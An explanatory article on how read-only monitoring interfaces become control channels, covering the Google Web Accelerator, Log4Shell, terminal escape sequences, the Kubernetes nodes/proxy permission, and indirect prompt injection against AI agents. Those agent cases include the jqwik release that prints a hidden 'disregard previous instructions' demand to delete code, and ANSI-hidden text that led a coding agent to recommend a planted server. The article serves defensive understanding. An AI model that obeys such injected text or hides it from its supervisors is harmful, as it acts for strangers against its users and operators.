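# How read-only monitoring interfaces become control channels over AI systems

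## What a read-only monitor is, and how reading can lead to action

Monitoring means watching a computer system while it runs to check whether it works. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, uses the term for gathering, summarising and displaying live figures such as query counts, error counts and the time each query takes. Monitoring uses *telemetry*, the data a system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introductory guide to a common toolkit for producing such data, describes its main forms. Logs are timestamped text records of events. Metrics are numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate. A trace follows one request through the services that handle it. A *dashboard* shows the most important metrics on one screen, and an *alert* sends a notice to a pager, an inbox or a ticket queue when something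 looks wrong.

Operators usually think of all this as *read-only*, meaning that it should return information and change nothing. Whether that holds depends on what enforces it, and sometimes nothing does. A *control channel* is any path by which one party can influence what a system does, whether or not anyone planned it. A read-only interface becomes a control channel when somebody can use it, or the data that pass through it, to alter the system on the other side.

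### One record's way round the loop

When a visitor to an online shop opens a product page and the database fails to respond, the server returns an error. It also writes a log line with the time, the page address, the error code and the visitor's browser. An error counter goes up by one. Once the count passes a threshold that an engineer set months ago, an alert goes out. The engineer on duty opens the dashboard, sees that the errors began just after the latest release, reads the log lines to find which part failed, and restores the previous version. The shop now runs different software, and its next log lines record how that software behaves.

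The log line did not change the shop directly, but it helped bring the change about. People pay to store records because the records sometimes lead someone to act, so a read-only interface should not be required to have no influence at all. Operators want only that reading itself leaves the system alone, and that any change that follows comes from someone with the authority to decide on it.

An *observer* is any person, program or AI model assigned to read a system's state and not to change it. An *actor* is any person, program or AI model that can change it. The engineer in the shop is an observer at the dashboard and an actor a minute later at the release tool. Switching like this is ordinary, and it is one reason the two roles are hard to keep separate.

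### Four routes by which control enters

*Excess authority* means that the observer's credentials or position allow more than reading. For example, a night watchman only has to look into each office, but his employer gives him a master key that also opens the cash room. Anyone who can trick the watchman or steal the key can then get into any room in the building. Similarly, a monitoring program has excess authority if it logs in to a database as an administrator because that account was already available.

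*Injected content* is text that an outsider gets into the record and that a later reader treats as an instruction or as trusted advice. Suppose a fraudster calls a firm and says that a supplier has changed its bank account. The receptionist writes this down, and the bookkeeper finds the note in the firm's own message book and pays the new account. The fraud works even though the note accurately records what the caller said. Telemetry contains a lot of text that outsiders can control. For example, OpenTelemetry's list of web request details includes the query in the address and the browser's description of itself, and a visitor can set both to almost anything. Usually a person or another program has to respond to the text before it does harm, but in the Log4Shell flaw of 2021, the logging software itself could fetch and run code when it processed a hostile message.

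A monitor can also affect the system it monitors through *shared resources*, which are processors, memory, networks or services that both use. A fault in either one can then stop the other. Monitoring can also add load, just as office staff who phone the help desk every minute to ask whether it is busy keep it busy with their calls.

*Feedback* occurs when people or a training process respond to a measurement in a way that changes the thing measured. A call centre that starts ranking its staff by the length of their calls will soon have shorter calls, but some callers' problems will remain unsolved. With AI models, the response can be automatic. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, uses a score called the *reward* to decide which of a model's behaviours to strengthen. Developers may include users' ratings in that score. They may also include, on purpose or by accident, a judgement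 of the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before its answer or action), so that a tool for monitoring the model also helps to train it.

No single remedy covers all four. Taking the master key away from the watchman does nothing for the callers.

### What "safe" means on the web

The web has had a formal notion of reading without changing for decades. Browsers and servers communicate by HTTP, a protocol in which every request includes a *method* that states its purpose. GET retrieves a page, POST submits data for processing, such as a completed form, and DELETE removes something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, also known as RFC 9110, calls a method *safe* if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only". This means that the client, the browser or other program sending the request, neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. Of these three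 methods, only GET is safe.

The definition depends only on what the client asks for, so a safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and Fielding counts the request as safe even if the log eventually fills the disk and the server fails. (That would be a small case of shared resources.) Clicking on an advertisement is also a safe request, though it often charges the advertiser. The client did not ask for these effects and so is not accountable for them.

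Safety therefore depends on the server. A GET request is a few lines of text, and nothing in them can stop the program that receives them from emptying a table instead of returning a page. Fielding gives the example of an address ending in "page?do=delete". A browser that sends a GET request for that address has made a proper safe request, but whether anything is deleted depends on what the site's programmer wrote. This is why the standard makes the site's owner responsible for refusing the deletion when the request uses a safe method.

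Other people's software depends on the promise that GET is harmless. Search engine crawlers follow the links they find, and some programs fetch pages before anyone has asked for them. Neither can inspect the server's code beforehand to check that a request is safe.

### The Google Web Accelerator, 2005

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program meant to speed up browsing. One of its methods was *prefetching*: while the user read a page, the program downloaded the pages it linked to, so that they would be ready if the user clicked. Ordinary links send GET requests, so prefetching should have been harmless under the HTTP standard.

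Two days later, *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reported that it was not. A few customers of 37signals, a software company, had complained that their accounts on its applications Basecamp and Backpack had vanished. The company traced the deletions to the accelerator. Its applications used plain links for actions such as deleting, and the accelerator had followed them like any other links. Jason Fried, the company's president, told Hicks that 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, could not stay logged in to his Apple e-mail, apparently because the accelerator fetched the sign-out link as soon as he had signed in.

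Two precautions that developers had relied on failed. The first was putting delete links behind a login page, where a crawler cannot reach them because it has no account. The accelerator worked alongside the user's browser after the user had logged in, so its requests carried the user's authority; Rumble's sign-out link could not have ended his session otherwise. The second precaution was a box that asks "are you sure?". Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that prefetching bypassed it. The box appears only when somebody clicks a link, and the accelerator fetched links without a click.

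This was a clear case of excess authority. The program only needed to read, but it held a login that could delete, and the only safeguard against deletion was the convention that GET requests should not change data.

Google had tried to guard against this danger. Marissa Mayer, its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, because links that perform a function typically have one. She acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong, and an address such as "/account/delete/17" can trigger a deletion without a question mark.

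People argued loudly over who was to blame. Heinemeier Hansson, writing for the 37signals side in *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, compared the program to a faulty car, but many of his own readers disagreed. One recalled that search crawlers had already damaged pages on Instiki, a program for running wikis, by following its "revert" links. Fried admitted that deletions belonged behind buttons, which can send POST, but thought Google had to deal with the web as it was. The rule about GET predated the dispute. *Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces an earlier version of the standard, under which GET "should never" mean anything except retrieval. By 2005 the wording was "SHOULD NOT", and *Google Web Accelerator and PHP* (2005) describes that section as frequently violated.

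Willison first defended the developers, arguing that "SHOULD NOT" in internet standards allows exceptions for good reasons. He then changed his mind because, even without an accelerator, a hostile web page could make a logged-in visitor's browser send the same dangerous GET request.

When the accelerator returned that October, Quoderat's *GET requests and "wings fall off" buttons* (2005) likened a destructive GET link to a "wings fall off" button on the arm of an airliner seat. Bicking disagreed in *Google at it again* (2005), arguing that HTML, the language of web pages, gave developers no simple way to make a link send POST, and that everyone who used the web knew GET was not always safe. He also listed as an improvement that the new version skipped links with question marks, so the May version may not have behaved as Mayer described.

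The critics of 37signals were right that the developers had broken the promise, but Google had still risked its users' data on a promise it could not check. One of Bicking's examples would also remain a problem however disciplined developers were. Opening an e-mail is reading, but it also marks the message as read. The reader wants that change, but a program that opens the message in advance marks it as read before the reader has seen it, even though no one has misused GET.

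### When an AI agent does the reading

Google's chapter defines an alert as "a notification intended to be read by a human". For most of the history of monitoring, a person read the record and decided whether to change anything. People are slow at this and not always reliable. According to the same chapter, when alerts come too often, employees skim or ignore them, including the real ones. But an engineer who finds a command in the field for a customer's browser name will probably wonder why it is there.

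That reader is now often an *AI agent*, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. A *tool* is a function in other software that the model can call, such as one that searches the logs or restarts a server. The model chooses when to call it. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

Vendors sell AI monitoring agents as a way to resolve incidents faster. InfoQ (2026) quotes Madhu Balaji, an architect at Amazon's cloud division AWS, as saying that engineers paged at 2 a.m. routinely need hours to piece the telemetry together. AWS's DevOps Agent, on general sale since March 2026, starts work as soon as an alert arrives. It reads logs, metrics and program code, and it can reach customers' own systems through MCP. AWS reports that in one incident at Western Governors University the agent cut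 the time to a fix from an estimated two hours to 28 minutes. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 copies of a similar product, Azure SRE Agent, on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. These figures come from the sellers, but the trend is clear. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes smaller teams using such agents to find causes and speed up patching.

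The way a model reads matters more than speed. *Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that makes it follow someone other than its user or developer. It is *indirect* when it arrives through data the model reads. A post from the protocol's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains that this works because language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page or an e-mail. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that needed only the description of a calendar event, a tool for reading the calendar and a tool for running code. An agent that investigates the shop's errors reads the browser name in the log as content too. If the agent can also restart servers or change settings, text written by a stranger can lead to an action within seconds.

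MCP has a label similar to HTTP's safe methods. Since March 2025, a tool's provider has been able to mark it with "readOnlyHint", meaning that the tool does not modify its environment. The program that runs the agent may then skip asking the user for permission. As with GET, the label does not guarantee the behaviour, so a dishonest provider can put it on a tool that deletes files. The protocol's designers were more cautious than the web's. They tell client programs to treat labels as unreliable unless there is another reason to trust the server, and to assume that an unlabelled tool may be destructive. Even an accurate label covers only one tool. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself, but riskier in a session where the agent can also send data out. For firm guarantees, the Model Context Protocol post points to network controls and to sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit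 what a program can reach.

Customers can also restrict the agent itself. Microsoft offers a review mode, in which a person approves each action, and an autonomous mode, in which pre-approved sub-agents act on their own. A third setting, Reader mode, lets the agent investigate but not change anything. This limits the agent's authority, though far less strictly than the one-way data links used at some high-security sites. Injected content remains a risk because the agent still reports its findings and recommends actions, and an engineer who receives the report at 2 a.m. may well follow the recommendations.

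## Log4Shell: a log message that ran code

Injected content usually has no effect unless a reader acts on it. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw disclosed in December 2021, worked without one. It was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write their logs, and it let a stranger run code on a server by getting the server to log the right text. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages.

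### From a browser name to a running program

Suppose a visitor opens a product page in the online shop described earlier. The browser sends a description of itself, which the visitor controls, and the shop's server uses Log4j to log it.

Log4j can replace short placeholders, called *lookups*, with values as it writes text to a log. For example, an administrator who puts the date placeholder in the log's configuration file gets the current date on every line. Apache's manual lists more than a dozen kinds of lookup, including ones for Java settings and the location of the configuration file.

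The vulnerable versions of Log4j put the visitor's text into the log line, then searched the line for placeholders and evaluated those too. A visitor could therefore make the library perform a lookup by sending a placeholder instead of a browser name.

Most lookups only produce text, but one used JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, which lets a Java program fetch an object from a directory by name. An application might use it to get its database connection settings. The name can include the directory's address, and Log4j did not check whose directory it was. A visitor could give the address of his own server, whose reply could cause Java to load code and run it inside the shop's application. The visitor's code could then do whatever the application could, such as read the customer database.

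Log4Shell worked as if a receptionist, asked to write down a caller's message, rang the number in it and did whatever the person who answered told her. The visitor's request could be an ordinary GET, which the HTTP standard defines as a safe method, because the damage came from logging the request.

Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum, because the attack was simple and needed neither an account nor any action by a user, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The review was the first investigation by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts.

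### Why a logging library could fetch objects

The feature began as a convenience for administrators. In July 2013 Woonsan Ko, a user of the library, wanted each of his web applications to have its own log file. A JNDI lookup would let Log4j choose the right file for each entry without extra code in the applications. On the project's mailing list, Ralph Goers, one of the maintainers, told Ko this "should be easy to do" and invited him to supply the code (*Lookup support for JNDI resources?*, Ko, 2013). Ko's feature request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, asks for lookups "in the configuration", which the people running a server write themselves. The project accepted his code on 18 July, the day after the exchange with Goers.

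Ko's request was reasonable, but the requested feature became dangerous because Log4j also expanded placeholders inside messages. Anyone whose text reached the log could therefore use a tool meant for administrators. According to *what if log4shell were to happen today* (2025), a talk from the Log4j project at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, somebody had noticed the problem as early as 2014. The project classified it as a feature and kept it because the maintainers were strongly committed to backward compatibility.

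Researchers had also warned about JNDI itself. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers showed how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, and others published related work in 2017 and 2019. Apparently nobody who knew this was also thinking about how Log4j handled messages. In *Teaching Logging*, Christian Grobmeier, another maintainer, describes the flaw as "a feature we added, forgot, and someone discovered how to exploit".

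The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have found the flaw, if the reviewer had known enough about JNDI security. The volunteers did not have the resources for such a review, and they told the Board that automated security testing would have missed the flaw. This explanation is probably right but incomplete because, if the FOSDEM account is accurate, somebody saw the behaviour and the project decided to keep it. A reviewer would also have had to think of a log message as hostile input, when most programmers thought of logging only as a way to find problems.

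### The race to patch

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021. Log4j's developers work in public, so from 29 November anyone could read their discussion of a fix on the code-hosting site GitHub. They tagged a release candidate on 6 December. Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, shared a partly redacted screenshot of an attack in a post on the messaging service WeChat. Apache released version 2.15.0 on 10 December, earlier than planned. The Board suspected that BoundaryX or someone connected with it had worked out the flaw by studying the release candidate, but could not confirm this.

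Attackers and researchers then began scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempts per second. Researchers also kept finding flaws in Log4j, including another way to run code. Apache issued three more updates before the end of the month, so organisations that had just upgraded had to upgrade again.

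Finding the library was often harder than upgrading it. Log4j was embedded in other products, and Apache, like most open-source projects, had no list of its users. Some organisations keep a "software bill of materials", an inventory of the components in their programs, which should have helped. The Board spoke to groups representing such organisations, and none reported using the inventories to find vulnerable copies. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

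The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and said vulnerable copies would likely stay in use for a decade or longer. It was surprised to find that attackers had exploited the flaw "at lower levels than many experts predicted", and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

The Board itself recognised that the second finding deserves some caution. No central body collected reports of break-ins, many organisations did not record whether attackers had used this particular flaw, and researchers' scans looked much like attacks. Even so, one company reported investigating several ransomware cases from early 2022 that began with Log4j, and others reported seeing state-backed groups use the flaw. The evidence supports the claim that no catastrophe had come to light by July 2022, but it gives much less reason to rule out quiet intrusions.

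### How much vulnerable Log4j remains

Nobody counts the copies of Log4j in use, so the nearest substitute is the number of downloads from Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, which the company Sonatype maintains. Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports 299,643,258 downloads of Log4j that year, of which 13 per cent, nearly 40 million, still contained Log4Shell. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* reports a later Sonatype figure of 42 million vulnerable downloads for 2025. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* reports that the vulnerable share ranged from 8 to 29 per cent among ten large countries and was highest in India.

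ASIS's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell* reports that David Nalley, Apache's president, told the US Senate in February 2022 that the unpatched version made up about 30 per cent of downloads, or 10,000 an hour. Even the higher figure for 2025 is an improvement, since it works out at fewer than 5,000 an hour.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many running systems are vulnerable, though. An automated build may fetch the same file every night, and a company may install a single download on thousands of machines. Still, four years after safe versions appeared, developers and their build systems were downloading vulnerable ones in large numbers. So far, the Board's forecast of a decade looks realistic.

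### Control sequences in logs

Administrators had reason to distrust log text long before 2021. They often read logs in a *terminal*, a window that displays text and accepts typed commands. A terminal displays most characters but treats some sequences as instructions to change the colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. These *control sequences* begin with an invisible "escape" character and date from when terminals were separate machines.

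In Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003), H D Moore described how text in a log could control the terminal displaying it. An attacker requests a page from a web server and puts a control sequence in the address. The Apache web server, a different program from Log4j, writes the address to its error log unfiltered. When an administrator displays the log, the terminal carries out the sequence. An attacker could make two terminal programs of the time, Eterm and rxvt, save a file with contents the attacker had chosen.

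Moore illustrated this with an invented administrator, Jim, who keeps a window open on his servers' error logs to catch faults before customers call. An intruder sees the window in a screenshot on Jim's website. He requests a specially written address from one of the servers, which makes Jim's terminal save a hostile file on Jim's workstation. The intruder then uses the file to begin taking over the workstation, stealing Jim's login keys and removing embarrassing photographs of himself from the web server, which he had earlier failed to break into directly.

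"There is nothing new in this paper," Moore wrote, since people had been attacking terminals this way for more than ten years. He thought terminals should be responsible for preventing the attacks, because nobody can make sure every program filters its output. Red Hat's *RHSA-2003:083* (2003), a security notice from a company that distributed the Apache web server, announced a version that kept control characters out of the logs and rated the problem's severity as "Low". But twenty years later, stok (2023), in *weponizing plain text ansi escape sequences as a forensic nightmare*, showed that several common commands for reading log files still passed control sequences to the terminal.

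### The same trick with an AI agent reading

Many AI tools now run in terminals. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote a small program that sends a document to a language model and prints the summary. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that when a web page contained hidden instructions, the model put control sequences in its answer, which made the terminal change colour, move the cursor and clear the screen. In some terminals the output could also write to the user's clipboard.

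Here the terminal was still the target, as in Moore's paper. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) instead used the terminal to hide text from a person while a model read it. The security company tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a tool whose reply described the user's computers. A control sequence turned one sentence white on a white background, so the user saw only a harmless description. The model also read the hidden sentence, which named a server for downloading Python software, and recommended that server to the user. Anyone supervising the agent by watching its screen would have missed the hidden sentence.

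In May 2026, a real software release used the same method. Version 1.10.0 of jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, printed a sentence telling the reader to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. A control sequence then erased the sentence from the terminal, but it remained in output captured by other programs, including coding agents running tests. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that the maintainer did this openly, as a protest against generative AI. The release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents, and the source code was public. Security scanners look for things like network calls and changes to files, so they had little to detect in a printed line of text. A user noticed the sentence two days after the release.

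Snyk, another security company, describes a single case, in which Claude Code flagged the instruction, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. Snyk was concerned that a weaker agent might have obeyed.

### What a patch can remove

To block the attack, Log4j's maintainers stopped the library from expanding placeholders in messages by default. On 11 December 2021 Goers went further with a change titled *Disable JNDI by default*. In Log4j 3 the JNDI lookup is in a separate module. Some operators who could not upgrade deleted the single file containing the lookup. Others blocked outgoing connections so that a server could not reach the attacker's directory. Filtering incoming requests for suspicious text was less dependable, because people on Twitter were soon sharing ways to disguise it. Programs could keep writing logs with these measures in place, because a logging library does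 not need to interpret what a visitor types.

Control sequences are also easy to make harmless if the programmer remembers to do it. According to Trail of Bits, every sequence that modern terminals recognise starts with the same byte, so a program can replace that byte with a harmless character before it displays anything. This removes some colour and formatting.

No single byte marks an English sentence as an instruction. *protestware for coding agents* says any harm in the jqwik case depended on the reader "treating English sentences as commands". But an agent repairing a failed build often should do roughly that, since error messages contain instructions to install missing packages and deprecation warnings list replacement functions. Filtering out all such sentences would remove much of the output's useful content. The agent therefore has to judge which advice to take. The crude demand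 in jqwik was easy to reject, but researchers have steered AI operations agents with poisoned telemetry.

Better training may improve that judgement, but developers cannot remove a language model's ability to act on text the way operators deleted Log4j's lookup file, because people use language models for that ability. Operators can still limit the damage from a mistake. An unpatched server could not fetch the attacker's code if its outgoing connections were blocked. Similarly, an agent that accepts jqwik's instruction cannot carry it out without permission to delete files.

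## Kubernetes: a metrics permission that allowed commands

Withholding permissions protects a system only if administrators know what each permission allows. In January 2026 the security researcher Graham Helton showed that a common Kubernetes permission allowed far more than its name suggested. Administrators gave it to monitoring tools for collecting metrics, but it also let the tools run commands inside other applications.

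Kubernetes is free software for running applications across many machines. Developers pack each application into a *container* with the files it needs. Kubernetes chooses a machine to run the container and restarts the container if it fails. Containers run in small groups called *pods*. The machines are called *nodes*, and together they form a *cluster*. One cluster may hold a company's website, customer records and AI models.

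### Resources and verbs

People and programs normally manage a cluster through its *API server*, which checks each request and can log it. Each node also runs a program called the *kubelet*, which starts the node's containers and accepts some requests directly over the network. Other programs can fetch metrics and logs from the kubelet. They can also have it run a command inside a container, which helps engineers investigate faults.

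A Kubernetes permission consists of a resource and a verb. "Get" on pods/log allows reading a pod's logs, while "create" on pods/exec allows running commands in the pod, because Kubernetes treats a command as a write operation. Administrators group these permissions into a role and assign it to a person or to a *service account*, the identity a program uses. A role that contains only "get" therefore looks read-only.

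Kubernetes' official reference page, *Kubelet authentication/authorization*, lists separate resources for a few of the kubelet's functions, such as metrics, statistics and logs, and assigns all the others to the resource nodes/proxy. For years, these included checking a node's health, listing its pods and running commands in them.

Monitoring tools came to need nodes/proxy partly because of a security improvement. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2862* (2024), the design document for a later remedy, the tools used to read health checks and pod lists from a kubelet port that required no login. Kubernetes now closes that port by default, and many tools switched to a port that requires a login, where reading the same data required the nodes/proxy permission.

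### A GET request that starts a command

Typing commands into a container requires a connection that carries text both ways throughout the session. Ordinary HTTP requests do not provide one, but the WebSocket protocol does. A WebSocket connection must begin with an HTTP GET request that asks the server to switch protocols. GET is one of HTTP's "safe" methods, but the connection it opens here can carry anything.

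Suppose an attacker has taken over a monitoring tool whose service account has "get" on nodes/proxy. The attacker sends the kubelet a GET request to open a WebSocket connection, with a URL that specifies a container and a command to run in it. The kubelet authenticates the account and translates GET into the verb "get". Running commands has no separate resource, so the kubelet treats this as a request for nodes/proxy. It then queries the API server, which confirms that the account may "get" nodes/proxy. The kubelet switches the connection to WebSocket and runs the command without checking for "create".

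Helton demonstrated this on versions 1.34 and 1.35 with an account that had no other useful permission. He sent a test command over WebSocket, and the kubelet ran it, printing the container's name. When he sent the same command in a POST request, the kubelet rejected it because the account lacked the "create" permission.

A bank would make the same mistake if it allowed a customer's accountant to phone for balances, checked at the start of each call only that she was allowed to phone, and then made any transfer she asked for.

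The attack depends on two design flaws. The kubelet chooses which verb to check from the HTTP method that opens the connection, regardless of the operation that follows. It also groups commands with harmless readings under nodes/proxy, so a tool that needs the readings also gets access to the commands. Correcting the verb would stop the attack because the kubelet would then require "create". Giving commands their own resource would keep monitoring tools from running them, but anyone with "get" on the new resource could still do so. Helton thought this second change alone would only postpone the problem.

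### Why the audit log misses the command

The Kubernetes API server can keep an audit log, but only of requests that pass through it. When an engineer runs a command this way, the log entry can show who sent it, which pod it went to and the full text of the command.

An attacker who connects straight to the kubelet bypasses that record. The API server receives, and can log, only the kubelet's query about whether the account may "get" nodes/proxy. Fetching a container's logs from the kubelet produces the same query, so an investigator cannot tell from the entry whether the tool read a log or ran a command. The kubelet also caches recent answers, so a command sent soon after a legitimate reading may not produce even that entry.

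The cluster's operators would therefore have had trouble finding out whether anyone had used this technique before Helton published it.

### Who held the permission

Helton searched public *Helm charts*, packages for installing software on Kubernetes, and found 69 that mention the permission. They include charts for the monitoring products Prometheus, Datadog, Grafana, Elastic and New Relic. Some grant the permission only if the customer turns on an optional feature, so an installation that uses one of these charts is not necessarily vulnerable.

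An attacker needs the credentials of an account with the permission and a network path to the kubelet's port. He can then run commands in any pod on the nodes he can reach, including the system pods that run the cluster, and collect more credentials as he goes. Edera, which sells software for isolating containers, reproduced the attack in *Your Monitoring Stack Just Became a RCE Vector* and pointed out that containers running AI models may hold model weights worth millions.

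OpenFaaS, whose chart is on Helton's list, argued that the finding "isn't as scary as it sounds". Its engineers also reproduced the attack, using the account for their product's copy of Prometheus to read a secret key from another container. But they stressed that ordinary OpenFaaS users never see that account's credentials and that a well-run cluster restricts access to the kubelet's port.

OpenFaaS is right that an outsider cannot break into a cluster this way. But operators give a monitoring tool few permissions to limit the damage if someone breaks into the tool, and here the restricted permissions did not do that. Restricting access to the kubelet's port does not help much in that case either, because a tool that collects data from the kubelet needs that access.

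OpenFaaS also made the doubtful claim that collecting metrics requires nodes/proxy. The kubelet had a separate permission for metrics before Helton's report, although a tool that fetches them through the API server, or that also lists pods, could still need nodes/proxy. Three years earlier, Simpson (2023), a Prometheus user, told a mailing list in *Is there any reason prometheus should have nodes/proxy permissions in ClusterRole* that a security scanner had flagged the permission in a chart for Kubecost, a tool that tracks spending. He removed it and saw no change in the metrics. The chart's developers could not say why they needed the permission, but insisted that he keep it.

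Ben Kochie, a Prometheus developer, guessed that the permission was left over from an older way of collecting data. He warned that scanners often raise false alarms, and then submitted a change himself. The Kubecost and main Prometheus charts were still on Helton's list in 2026. Whoever removes a permission gets the blame if something breaks, while leaving it in place seems harmless until an attacker uses it.

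### "Working as intended"

Helton reported the problem to the Kubernetes security team on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the team closed the report as "working as intended" and declined to give the problem a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Helton published his findings three days later and included the team's reply.

The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky but did not want to add a special check for commands. Such a check would need matching changes in the kubelet and the API server, so that both required "get" and "create" for the same request. The team called this "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred KEP-2862, a plan to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they would no longer need nodes/proxy.

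Helton's best reply was that Kubernetes had already fixed the same mistake elsewhere. Rory McCune, who blogs as raesene, had described it in *When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (2024). He gave a test user "get" but not "create" on pods/exec, the ordinary permission for running commands through the API server. Kubernetes 1.29 refused the user's command, but version 1.31 accepted the same command from a user with the same rights, because the standard command-line tool had switched to WebSocket and now opened its connections with GET.

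This behaviour, too, was once considered correct. A feature request for an additional check on "create", filed with Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, describes the behaviour as expected but confusing to customers. Kubernetes 1.35 added that check for pods/exec, and a comment in the code describes the earlier result as an "unexpected side effect". It is hard to see why the same result should be unintended in the API server but intended in the kubelet.

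Helton also argued that Kubernetes applies different rules depending on the route a request takes, since the API server refused his command and the kubelet ran it. This argument is weaker because he sent the command to the API server as a POST and to the kubelet over WebSocket, changing both the route and the method. His earlier test suggests that the method made the difference, because the kubelet had also refused a POST.

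Helton also objected that KEP-2862 would leave the flaw in place. KEP-2862 moved health checks, pod lists and configuration data out of nodes/proxy but left the functions for running commands grouped under it. It argues that an attacker who can already use one of those functions gains nothing from the others. This is a fair argument for keeping them in one group, but it does not explain why "get" permission should be enough to use them.

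A check on "create" would have protected clusters once their owners installed the update, with no other changes needed, but monitoring tools could still have read every container's logs on the nodes they reached. Narrower permissions also prevent that log access, but only for owners who adopt them.

### Version 1.36 and the slow move away from nodes/proxy

KEP-2862 became generally available in version 1.36, in April 2026. The narrower permissions had been on by default since version 1.33, and operators can no longer turn them off. A tool that only needs a list of pods can now have "get" on nodes/pods, and one that needs metrics can have "get" on nodes/metrics.

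According to Kubernetes (2026), when the kubelet receives a request for one of the newly separated functions, it first checks for the narrow permission and, if the account lacks it, checks for nodes/proxy. This fallback keeps existing tools working after an upgrade, as the designers intended. It also means that an account that held nodes/proxy before the upgrade can still run commands until the operator removes that permission from its role.

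Zwindler's blog post *nodes/proxy GET* gives useful advice on cleaning up roles, but its table lists "get" on nodes/proxy as no longer allowing commands from version 1.33. Helton's tests on two later versions and the official documentation contradict this. The title of *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production* is also premature, because the permission still allows commands (RBAC, role-based access control, is the permission system described above).

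Some suppliers have moved:

| Software | What changed |
|---|---|
| Datadog (monitoring) | Supported the narrower permissions by January 2026, according to Helton, though its chart still mentioned nodes/proxy |
| OpenTelemetry (telemetry collection) | Charts request nodes/pods on Kubernetes 1.33 and later, and nodes/proxy on older versions |
| Rook (storage) | Removed nodes/proxy in version 1.19.1 |

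Rook's case was especially serious because, as zwindler points out, the same service account could also read every secret stored in the cluster.

Other tools had yet to change when version 1.36 appeared. The Kubernetes announcement said that tools such as Prometheus "can update" their default roles, and that dozens of widely used charts carried the risk in their default settings. It gave no date for withdrawing nodes/proxy from monitoring, saying only that this "may eventually" happen. Edera expected most production clusters to remain unprotected until 2027 or later. The forecast is plausible, even though Edera has a product to sell, because each supplier has to change its chart and each customer then has to install the new version.

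In *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* (2026), Limanowski and Brown of the security firm Horizon3.ai recommend three steps that operators can take sooner: searching every role for nodes/proxy, using a policy tool to reject new roles that contain it, and letting only the API server and approved monitoring tools reach the kubelet's port.

### Judging a permission by what it can do

On 28 January 2026, two days after Helton published, the Kubernetes project strengthened the warnings on its page about ways to bypass the API server. The page advises against granting nodes/proxy "even with just the get verb". Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* also states that "get" on this resource is not read-only.

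Earlier documentation had warned that nodes/proxy could be used to run commands. But Edera observes that security teams scrutinise anyone who has "create" on pods/exec and rarely anyone who has "get" on nodes/proxy. Those reviewers relied on the verb, which in Kubernetes reflects how a request arrives rather than what it does. To find out what an account can do, a reviewer has to list the functions its permissions reach and check what each one does, or try the most dangerous one with that account's credentials on a test cluster.

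The narrower permissions pass this test because the functions under nodes/metrics return measurements and don't run commands, so it no longer matters much whether the kubelet gets the verb right. Edera's own product blocked the attack in a similar way, though by accident. The part that runs commands accepts only POST, so it rejected the WebSocket request even after the kubelet had approved it.

Kubernetes permission verbs don't limit direct access to *etcd*, the database in which Kubernetes stores the state of the cluster. Programs log in to etcd with certificates, and there is no widely accepted way to give one certificate fewer rights than another. According to the Kubernetes page, a certificate issued only for checking etcd's health can typically read and change everything in the database. A health checker with such a certificate has control of the whole cluster, even if its code only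 checks whether etcd is running.

Even a permission that only allows reading can lead to control if the data include credentials. Helton advises anyone who can read container logs through the kubelet to search them for passwords and keys, because applications sometimes log them by mistake. An attacker who finds an administrator's key can log in as the administrator, and the API server will authorise his requests.

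## Database tools for AI agents whose read-only mode allowed writes

A sales manager might ask an AI agent which customers stopped ordering last year. The agent has to query the company's database to answer, but developers cannot write every query in advance because they don't know what the manager will ask. They often let the agent write its own queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. SELECT retrieves data; INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change it; and DROP removes whole tables. An agent that misunderstands a request, or obeys an instruction that a stranger has planted, could send any of these commands.

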